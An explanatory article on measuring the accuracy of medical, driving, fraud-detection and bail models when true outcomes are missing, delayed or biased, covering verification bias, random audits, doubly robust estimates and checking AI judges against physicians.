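Reports of the result can be misleading. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, an announcement from the developers' department, reports that EchoNext identified 77 percent of structural heart problems. EchoNext found 72.6 percent of the ill patients, and 77 percent is its accuracy on ill and healthy patients together.

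Echocardiogram records also have gaps. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a public version of the model on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Only 11.5 percent of the records included a severity grade for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, and the original labeling rule treats a missing entry as healthy. The researchers used other measurements to fill the gaps and found the disease in 278 patients whom the rule would have counted as healthy. Those patients made up under 1 percent of the assumed negatives but about one in eight of all the stenosis cases.

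The model's AUC for any structural disease was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on its developers' test set. Every patient in the study had an echocardiogram, and 47 percent had structural disease, so the result applies to people doctors already had a reason to examine.

### When only flagged patients get the decisive test

Columbia's researchers also ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without showing doctors the results. It flagged more than 7,500 as high-risk. Over the next year, 55 percent of those had an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of the echocardiograms found disease. Columbia DBMI estimates that testing the rest might have found about 2,000 more cases, assuming the same rate of disease. But doctors presumably ordered echocardiograms for patients who had symptoms or other warning signs, so the flagged patients who weren't tested were probably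 healthier, and the estimate may be too high.

When a test's result affects who gets the decisive check, scoring only the checked patients produces verification bias. Selective labels in payment systems cause the same problem. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer.

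| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 |
| Scan normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91 percent. It correctly cleared 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, an apparent specificity of 58 percent. Both percentages are badly wrong because three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only a tenth of the patients with normal scans did.

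Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the cancer rate among the checked patients in each row to everyone in that row, as in the last column:

sensitivity = 66.7 / (66.7 + 50) = 57%

specificity = 350 / (350 + 33.3) = 91%

The scan is therefore good at clearing healthy people and poor at finding cancer, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

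The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. Suppose the 40 patients who had a biopsy despite a normal scan did so because of worrying symptoms, and only 2 percent of the other 360 patients with normal scans have cancer. Then the scan missed about 12 cancers instead of 50, and its true sensitivity is about 85 percent, so the correction has made the estimate worse.

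Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a few people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 percent, and with none it would have been 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent for a cervical cancer test. One missed case among the women who had the decisive examination would have lowered it to 70 percent.

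*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate screening study, IP1-PROSTAGRAM, in which 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, after a separate computer program spotted a lesion. The correction for verification bias would use his result to estimate the cancer rate among the other 220.

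Day and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of people who test negative. This audit makes the assumption true by design, but for a rare disease it has to be very large. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people and flags 300, of whom 60 are ill. The evaluator checks a random 300 of the 9,700 unflagged people and finds them all healthy. As many as 1 percent of the unflagged people, or 97, could still be ill, so the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 38 to 100 percent.

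A random audit by echocardiogram is feasible because the test is harmless. Few people would accept a biopsy after a clear scan, so breast screening studies wait for interval cancers instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In screening, a biopsy can find a slow-growing cancer in a flagged woman, but two years of waiting may not reveal a similar cancer in an unflagged one. MASAI followed both trial groups in the same way, so its comparison between them is more reliable than either group's sensitivity figure.

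### Treatment, chance and delay

When people act on a correct prediction, they can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients, of whom 40 would die under ordinary care. Doctors see the flags and save 20 of the 40. The model's precision then appears to be 20 percent instead of 40, and it would appear even lower if the doctors had saved more of these patients.

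Past treatment can also distort what a model learns in training. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, because the hospital had given them more intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma, even though its training labels recorded whether patients had actually died.

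Running the model silently, as Columbia did, keeps its predictions from changing the outcome. But the outcome can still be affected by treatments that doctors give anyway. Estimating what would have happened without those treatments requires a comparison group or further assumptions.

Chance also limits what a score can show. If a model gives a patient a 10 percent risk of dying and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been right. Suppose half of the patients have a 10 percent risk and half have a 40 percent risk, and a model assigns every patient the correct risk. Its AUC would be only 0.70, and 60 percent of the patients in its high-risk group would survive. No model could do better without information that helps predict which patients within each group will die, so an evaluator who expected an AUC near 1 would reject even the best model possible without that information.

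Predictions of risk therefore need a second check, called calibration. If a model gives a group of patients a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent of them should have the outcome. The model that Otabor and colleagues tested ranked patients fairly well for aortic stenosis, with an AUC of 0.78. But the average probability it gave them was 40 percent, and only 5 percent had the disease. A hospital could use those scores to decide whom to examine first, but it shouldn't tell patients that the scores are their risks.

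The last difficulty is that outcomes take years to collect. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, and by then a developer may have replaced the software several times. Old scans with known outcomes let an evaluator test a new version immediately, although they have the same gaps in who had a biopsy. A sensible order is to test each version on old cases, then run it silently on current patients, and reserve the long trial for a workflow the hospital intends to keep.

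### What a randomized trial compares

An accurate answer helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and can do something useful about it. A randomized trial tests all these steps together. It randomly assigns patients, doctors or clinics to two ways of working, then compares what happens to everyone in each group, including patients whose doctors ignored the AI. This works without establishing which of the model's answers were right.

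*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomized trials of AI that screens ECGs for a weakly pumping heart. Doctors who received the AI's results diagnosed 36 percent more new cases, or about one extra case for every 204 patients screened. In the two trials where doctors decided who needed an echocardiogram, the number of referrals hardly changed, so the AI seems to have helped them choose the right patients. In the third trial, in Nigeria, every woman in the AI group received an echocardiogram, which could have produced extra diagnoses even if the AI had been useless.

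An extra diagnosis does not necessarily improve a patient's health. Abbaoui and colleagues report that trials of this kind have not shown improvements in hard clinical outcomes, so a hospital can't yet claim that the software saves lives. Early treatment may need longer to show a benefit, or the trials may be too small to detect one.

A trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, shows why the comparison has to include everyone, even patients who never took the test. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes how Hill and colleagues used a model to choose high-risk patients in England for testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63 percent of the high-risk patients in the AI group and 4.93 percent of those in ordinary care, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate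 was 9.41 percent among those in the AI group who had the test, but patients who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't, so comparing them with everyone in ordinary care is no longer a randomized comparison. The 5.63 percent figure is the fair measure of the program because it includes both the patients who had the test and those who didn't.

Language models need such trials too, but few studies come close. A review cited in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5 percent of evaluations of language models in health care had used real patient data. One of the larger exceptions, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared clinicians with and without an assistant built on an OpenAI model across 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. The assistant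 checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

Those error rates depend on expert opinion. The reviewers worked from the notes, so an assistant that prompted clinicians to write fuller notes could have improved the ratings more than the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

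That doesn't show that the assistant had no effect on health, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. If 4 percent of patients were still ill a week later, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 3.5 percent. The study supports the claim that clinicians made fewer documented errors, but it leaves open whether patients recovered more often.

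A later trial, ALLIANCE, found no improvement in accuracy from AI. In it, 82 doctors in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases using either ordinary search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with the AI and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent with the search tools. Without the second group, the 11-point rise would have looked like a benefit of AI. The doctors using AI took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, which could be worth paying for where doctors are scarce.

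A short trial can also miss slow changes in how people work. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in a separate before-and-after study, the share for colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors had started using AI routinely, though that study can't rule out other causes. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital should include it when evaluating the AI, especially if the software sometimes fails or is not available in every room.

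### Crashes as an outcome

Evaluators can score a self-driving system by counting its crashes, without an expert to label each maneuver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compared its own cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

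The result depends on which human drivers Waymo used for comparison. Those drivers need to have driven on similar roads in the same cities, since crash rates vary widely between places. Many minor crashes also go unreported, so an analyst has to estimate how many are missing. These choices could change the figure, but probably not the finding that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes. Even if the true human crash rate were half what Waymo assumed, its cars would still have had 64 percent fewer.

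Deaths are a more important outcome, but they are too rare to compare precisely over this distance. At the 2024 US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, crashes over 270 million miles of human driving would cause about three deaths, so one death more or fewer would change the comparison by about a third.

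## Recovering missing labels in fraud detection

Payment fraud often leaves no record, partly because once a fraud system blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether that payment was fraudulent. This produces selective labels, meaning that answers exist only for some cases because an earlier decision determined which ones anyone checked. Verification bias in medicine has the same cause.

The main remedy is a random audit, which checks cases chosen at random with a known probability, regardless of the model's predictions. Audits help when experts are scarce because a few hundred checked payments can represent many thousands. They correct expert error only if the labels for the audited cases come from something more reliable than an investigator's opinion.

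### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how payments get their labels in a system like the one their industrial partner uses:

1. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block requests that look clearly fraudulent.
2. Hand-written rules and a trained model give each authorized payment a risk score.
3. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and label their recent payments as genuine or fraudulent.
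4. Other cardholders notice payments they didn't make and dispute them. The resulting reversal, or chargeback, can take weeks or months.
5. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system counts it as genuine.

Investigators can check only a small fraction of payments. The larger of the study's two datasets has 54.8 million payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Almost all payments labeled "genuine" therefore have that label only because nobody complained about them.

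Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, gives an example of how much fraud goes unlabeled. The figures are illustrative and do not describe the network of Mastercard, where Dhama works. In the example, 10,000 of a million payments in a month are fraudulent.

| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| The system declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
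| The report hasn't arrived yet | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

The true fraud rate is 1 percent, but an estimate from these labels would be about 0.24 percent. The 2,300 labeled frauds also don't represent the rest, because they are mostly easy cases from banks that report promptly. The current system stopped 40 percent of all fraud, but an evaluator who scored it on the labeled frauds would conclude that it had caught none, because every labeled fraud is one that got through.

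### How a better model can look worse

Suppose two models each flag 100 payments from last year's records. Model A has learned what investigators look for, and it finds 60 frauds, all of which investigators had confirmed. Model B finds 80 frauds, but 30 are of a new kind that investigators never checked and cardholders never noticed, so the records list them as genuine payments. Measured against those records, model A's precision is 60 percent and model B's is 50 percent, although B's true precision is 80 percent.

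Label delay can also make a new model look worse than it is. In Dhama's example, only 2,500 of the 4,000 fraud reports, or 62.5 percent, have arrived. A model whose precision would be 80 percent once all the reports were in would appear to have a precision of 50 percent today. If the evaluator compares it with an older model's score on last year's payments, where the reports are complete, the new model will look worse than the older one. The evaluator needs to score both models on the same payments, after the same wait for reports.

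How long to wait depends on the payment system. In another of Dhama's illustrations, half of all chargebacks arrive within about 23 days and 90 percent within 77 days. For instant bank transfers, which have no chargeback process, Dhama assumes that half of the labels take 139 days or longer and that victims report only a fifth of the fraud.

A successful model also damages the data used to train its successor. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a model that did well when Stripe tested it on past payments. A model built the same way a year later, with newer data, did much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, which left the second with a distorted record of fraud to learn from. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' behavior don't explain so large a drop. *Train, Evaluate,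 Repeat*, another Stripe talk, by Senthil Nathan, says that models trained only on the payments a company allowed will "forget" how to detect the fraud it has been blocking.

### What a lenient judge can show

The best-known research on selective labels concerns bail. A judge who expects a defendant to commit another crime can keep that person in jail, and then nobody learns whether the judge was right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the released defendants learns only how often people reoffend when a judge has already decided that they probably won't, although it will be used to make predictions about a broader group.

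Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges despite missing labels. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), they could do this because courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Defendants are assigned to the judges at random, so the two groups are alike. The evaluator takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and has the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so court records show whether they reoffended. If fewer of them reoffended than of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

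A fraud team could use the same method if it assigned alerts at random to investigators who differ in strictness. But the method gives no information about people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so it can test an algorithm that would jail more people than that judge, but not one that would release more.

Other approaches need stronger assumptions. When the judge may have noticed something in court that the data don't record, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. To get a single figure, it assumes that the recorded data account for who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead fill in missing labels where decision-makers consistently reject the same sort of case, assuming those rejections were right. This supplies more labels, but it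 again makes the experts' shared opinion the standard for correct answers.

### Letting some payments through

A company that controls the decision can avoid most of these assumptions by occasionally overriding its model. Suppose the model is about to block 1,000 payments. The company chooses 50 at random and lets them through, and over the following weeks 30 of them prove fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore about 60 percent, give or take 14 points, but the company had to let 30 frauds through to measure it. Letting 200 payments through would halve the margin of error but allow about 120 frauds.

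Each of the 50 payments had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each represents 20 payments. The 30 frauds therefore represent 600 of the original 1,000. Weighting each case by one over its chance of selection is called inverse-probability weighting.

The same weights give the model's sensitivity. In Manapat's example, a company handles a million payments, and its model scores 100,000 of them above the blocking threshold. The company lets through a random 5 percent of those (5,000 payments), and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. That implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds turn up among the 900,000 payments that scored below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent.

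This calculation includes only reported low-scoring frauds. If a third of all low-scoring frauds went unreported, as in Dhama's example, there would be 15,000 of them and the model's sensitivity would be 84 percent.

Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments that score just above the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores. The company learns more from the doubtful cases, and nearly all the highest-scoring payments are fraud. In the invented figures below, 1,000 payments are again due to be blocked.

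| | Just above the threshold | High scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments due to be blocked | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being let through | 10% | 2% | |
| Let through | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Fraudulent | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Weight | 10 | 50 | |
| Estimated frauds | 160 | 550 | 710 |

Weighting raises the precision estimate from 52 percent (27 of 52) to 71 percent. Letting through 52 payments at a uniform rate would have allowed about 37 frauds instead of 27. But weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. If one of the 11 high-scoring frauds had been a genuine payment, the estimate would have dropped by five percentage points.

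The company has to record each payment's chance of selection when it makes the decision, and it must follow the result of the random selection. If an employee blocks the selected payments that look most dangerous, the weights will be wrong and precision will look too low.

Frauds that a model misses are hard to find because they are scattered among many genuine payments. If 0.2 percent of approved payments are fraudulent, investigators would have to check about 15,000 at random to find 30 frauds, which would take five months at 100 a day. Auditing riskier payments at a higher rate, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, would reduce the work.

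Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to check payments that are probably genuine, since every such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined. They instead reweighted the investigators' ordinary labels, using an estimate of how likely each payment was to be checked. This made their model worse. In the larger dataset, the fraudulent share of its top alerts fell from 73 to 68 percent. The two versions used somewhat different software, which may explain part of the drop, but the researchers attribute it to how payments were selected for checking. Investigators check payments because they look fraudulent, so the weights reduced the influence of the cases the model most needed to learn from. The reweighting worked when the researchers drew the labels at random from payments over €500.

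*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for evaluation. A random audit gives a representative sample of the payments. Without audits, a company that blocks every payment its model flags cannot validate the model's performance on them.

### Adding the model's own predictions

An audit of 50 payments ignores what the company already knows about the other 950. A doubly robust estimate uses that knowledge. It starts with a predicted chance of fraud for every payment, then corrects the predictions by how far off they were on the payments with labels:

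estimated fraud rate = average over all payments of [ f + (c / q) × (y − f) ]

Here *f* is the predicted chance that a payment is fraud, *c* is 1 if the payment has a label and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the payment's chance of getting a label, and *y* is the label, 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine.

The earlier audit of 50 payments can be used to correct a model's predictions. If the model gave all 1,000 payments a 70 percent chance of fraud, its predictions would add up to 700 frauds. They would be too low by 0.3 for each of the 30 audited frauds and too high by 0.7 for each of the 20 genuine payments, so they would overcount fraud in the audited sample by 5. Each audited payment represents 20 payments, so the overcount for all 1,000 is about 100, and the corrected estimate is 600 frauds, or 60 percent.

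Correct predictions also protect the estimate against wrong selection chances. Suppose the predictions average the correct 60 percent, but someone has recorded the chance of selection as 10 percent instead of 5. Weighting alone would then give 300 frauds instead of 600. The doubly robust estimate would still be 600, because the prediction errors on the audited payments cancel out and the wrong weight multiplies zero. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the selection chances are right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

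Good predictions also make the result more precise. If the model could correctly sort the 1,000 payments into one half with a 95 percent chance of fraud and the other with a 25 percent chance, the margin of error would shrink from 14 points to less than 10, with no extra audits.

Dhama's *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (2026) extends the idea to labels that didn't come from an audit. A fraud gets such a label only if the bank approves the payment, someone reports it and the report arrives in time, so *q*, the chance that a fraud is labeled, is the product of three chances. In the paper's stolen-card example, *q* is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.38, so each labeled fraud represents about 2.6 frauds. The full version of the estimate corrects each stage separately, and within a stage, a good prediction can make up for a badly estimated chance.

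These chances are estimates, and they are wrong if the bank acted on information that isn't in the data. Suppose a bank declines payments because of a private alert on the account. Those payments are more often fraudulent than similar-looking ones that it approved, so the method will underestimate the fraud it stopped. And if a bank declines every payment to a certain type of merchant, *q* is zero and the formula fails. Predictions are still available for those payments, but there are no labels to correct them. Dhama acknowledges that the recovered labels can't be validated directly, because the true answers are missing. A small random audit would supply some of them, and a company that can run one should do so before it trusts the more elaborate method.

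### Old labels and today's fraud

Even a perfect audit measures only past performance. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* that confirmation of fraud often arrives one to six months after the model's decision. They trained a second model to predict when the fraud model would make mistakes, and on two private datasets from a payment network it detected deterioration better than statistical checks did.

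Warnings from monitoring without labels are useful, but they can't replace labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such monitoring on about 590,000 online payments. It caught every simulated change in what the payments looked like. It missed the change in which the payments looked the same but different ones were fraudulent, which fraudsters have good reason to aim for.

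Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* that no monitoring method can, from the data alone, guarantee a low fraud rate among payments that a company is approving automatically today and whose labels haven't arrived. Two worlds could have identical records, including the payments, the scores and the results of all past audits, yet every payment in today's batch could be fraudulent in one world and none in the other. The company would see the same data in both worlds and make the same decision, and more past audits would not help. It therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

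Deng's procedure makes that assumption explicit:

1. Before looking at any audit results, the company sets the highest error rate it will accept, a list of possible score thresholds, and an allowance for how much the error rate could rise per day (or other period).
2. It audits a random share of payments, including those the model would otherwise handle alone.
3. For each threshold, it uses the labels that have arrived to calculate an upper limit on the past error rate, with a correction for testing many thresholds over many days.
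4. It adds the allowance multiplied by the average age of those labels.
5. If the total is within the acceptable rate, the model may handle those payments alone. Analysts decide the rest.

On one day in Deng's data, the company would have had audit results, on average 15 days old, for 6,643 low-scoring payments. Of these, 85 were fraudulent, a rate of 1.28 percent with an upper limit of 1.906 percent. The upper limit was below the acceptable rate of 2 percent, so with no allowance for change, the model could approve low-scoring payments without an analyst. It approved 2,777 that day, and 41 of them, or 1.48 percent, were fraudulent. Analysts decided another 490 payments and audited 308 of those the model approved, so they still reviewed about a quarter of the day's payments.

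The margin was small. If the company had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, 15 days would have added 0.15 points. The total of 2.06 percent would have been too high, and the company would have had to choose a stricter threshold.

Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets. The allowances in the last two rows are shares of the acceptable fraud rate, per day for IEEE-CIS, per hour for ULB-Worldline and per time step for Elliptic++.

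| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of payment | Online purchases | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
| Acceptable fraud rate among approved payments | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Actual rate, no allowance | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| Automated, no allowance | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Automated, 1% allowance | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
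| Automated, 2.5% allowance | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The high automation figures hold only if the company assumes that fraud doesn't get worse between the audits and the decision. That is a strong assumption because fraudsters try to get around the system, so the lower rows are a better guide to what a cautious company could automate. Most of the automated decisions are also approvals. Only the Bitcoin data justified automatic blocking, so the results provide little evidence about whether a company can safely block payments without human review.

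Deng simulated the audits by hiding the labels in already labelled datasets and revealing a random share after a delay. No analyst checked anything, and the procedure treated every revealed label as correct. Results for the European card payments depended heavily on which payments happened to be audited, with automation ranging from about 33 to 96 percent over ten random draws. A simpler policy, which set its threshold once from early audits, automated 88.6 percent of those payments and kept fraud far below the limit. But this dataset covers only two days, so a fixed threshold had little time to go out of date.

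For the online purchases, raising the audit rate from 5 to 10 percent cut the share of payments that people had to review from 27.0 to 23.2 percent, but raising it to 30 percent increased that share to 37.6 percent. With too few audits, the company can't justify automation, and with too many, the audits use up the time that automation saves. Delayed labels also reduce automation. At the same audit rate, automation of the Bitcoin cases fell from 75.3 percent when labels arrived at once to 42.4 percent when they took seven periods to arrive.

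Much depends on the allowance, which can't be determined from the data. Deng tried to derive one from past audits, but the audits were so sparse that the resulting limits on change were typically 8 to 16 times the acceptable fraud rate. In simulations where the allowance was half the true change, the procedure approved an unsafe threshold up to 61 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent when the allowance was right.

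An allowance that sounds strict can also have almost no effect. Deng also tested synthetic applications for bank accounts and expected an allowance of 10 percent of the limit per month to stop all automation, but 99.2 percent of it remained. The labels were only about a month old, so the allowance took up only a tenth of the 2 percent limit, and only 1.3 percent of the applications were fraudulent. A company should therefore publish its results for several allowances, along with the age of the labels, so that readers can see how much change would reverse the decision.

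### When investigators are fooled

Investigators can mislabel payments even when random selection makes the sample representative. Suppose they examine the 50 payments let through and call 30 fraudulent, but miss one fraud in five. The true number is then about 37 or 38, and the model's precision is 75 percent, not 60. More audits of the same kind would not fix this. A better model that catches the frauds investigators miss would get no credit for them.

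An evaluator who knows how often investigators are wrong can correct for it, as with other expert labels. Dhama suggests estimating the error rate from a subset of payments that someone else investigates independently, or from disputes in which the merchant's bank contests the chargeback with evidence. Without either, the evaluator can only report a range of scores. Planted test cases can also show how often investigators miss fraud of a known kind.

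Confirmed customer reports add evidence that investigators may not have had. A cardholder usually knows whether they bought a television last month. If an investigator clears a payment that the model flagged and the cardholder later disputes it successfully, the report can show that the model was right and the investigator was wrong. Audits of blocked payments should therefore stay open until the dispute period ends, and the company should record the investigator's verdict and the final outcome separately. The two are not fully independent, because investigators often base their verdict on a call to the same cardholder.

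Customers also make mistakes in their reports, and some lie. Dhama suggests that in a typical network, 5 to 15 percent of the genuine payments that receive a label may be marked as fraud, for instance because someone forgot a purchase, and 3 to 8 percent of frauds may be marked as genuine. How useful a report is depends on the type of fraud, and Dhama's second paper divides fraud into five groups.

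| Type of fraud | Who or what reveals it | Weakness of customer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card or account | The victim's dispute | Victims overlook small amounts |
| False dispute of a genuine purchase | Evidence against the cardholder | The report is itself the fraud |
| Invented identity that builds up credit, then defaults | The lender's write-off | There is no victim to report it |
| Dishonest merchant | Monitoring by the merchant's bank | Cardholders' disputes are not the main source of labels |
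| Scam in which the victim makes the payment | The victim, after realizing | The victim may first insist that the payment is genuine |

Customer reports are most useful for stolen cards. In scams, a victim who gets a call from an investigator may only repeat what the scammer told them, so a report made weeks later is much better evidence. With invented identities, there may be nothing for investigators or customers to find until the borrower disappears, so even a random audit would label the earlier payments as genuine.

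Dhama proves that when groups get their labels in different ways, estimating each group separately is more accurate than pooling them. Separate scores are also easier to interpret. A model scored only on chargebacks may be excellent at catching stolen cards, but its score is almost no evidence of whether it can stop a romance scam.

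## Combining a few expert labels with many machine grades

When experts are reliable but scarce, an evaluator can use a model judge (an AI model that grades another model's answers) for most of the grading and a few expert labels to correct for the judge's errors. The calculation is similar to the fraud team's doubly robust estimate, which corrected a model's predictions with a small random audit. The method addresses only the scarcity of experts, because it estimates the score they would have given if they had graded every case, including any mistakes they would have made.

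### Writing the standard once

Open-ended answers, such as advice to a patient, can't be matched against a one-word key. A rubric splits the grading into many small yes-or-no questions. Experts write the questions in advance and a model judge applies them to every answer, so grading another model takes no more of the experts' time.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to grade medical chats. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so an answer might gain points for urging the patient to call an ambulance and lose some for suggesting an unsafe dose. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search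 results. GPT-4.1 checked them against a total of 41,180 criteria, one at a time. At 30 seconds each, a physician would have needed about 343 hours.

For the NOHARM benchmark, experts rated a list of possible actions before anyone tested a model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the list by having eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case, then merging duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, and 3 or less means it should not.

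In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue immunotherapy after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the judge found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her preventive drugs and then a slower infusion, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer.

The latest version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

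### Good answers that the rubric doesn't list

A rubric gives credit only for what its writers anticipated. Suppose it awards eight points for ordering an established test, and a model instead recommends a newer test that would settle the diagnosis sooner. The model loses the eight points and gets no credit for the better suggestion.

NOHARM has the same weakness. The specialists could mark listed actions as acceptable alternatives to each other. But an action that matches nothing on the list earns no credit, and leaving out a recommended action counts as an omission. Collecting suggestions from eight models probably made the list longer than specialists would have written unaided, but a later model may still suggest an action that none of the eight did.

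Wu and colleagues found that their judge read too literally, often recording an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Because most of the severe errors were omissions, the harm rates probably depend partly on how explicitly each system writes.

To measure these effects, an evaluator can have specialists review a random sample of the points that models lost and decide whether each loss was fair. The specialists should also review a sample of the points that models won, because re-checking only the losses would introduce the bias of discrepant resolution. If the evaluator changes the rubric as a result of the review, they have to regrade every model.

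### Checking the judge against physicians

To validate a model judge, experts grade a random sample of the answers it grades, without seeing the judge's grades. The evaluator then compares the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for checking model judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* gives GPT-4.1's published macro-F1 against these grades as 0.709, and obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. On 52 HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* found that model judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, who scored only slightly higher, 0.728, against each other.

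This check covers only part of the benchmark, because all of the physician grades concern 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. In the study of Google's summaries, 85 percent of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the judge might be better or worse at applying those.

The physicians' grades are also a weak standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1 percent of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties. Differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82 percent of the variation in disagreement unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of that 82 percent came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

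NOHARM's judge did better, with an average kappa of 0.804 with three physicians on 1,410 labels, compared with 0.784 between the physicians themselves. That is good evidence that the judge can replace another physician of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the judge or the physicians are right.

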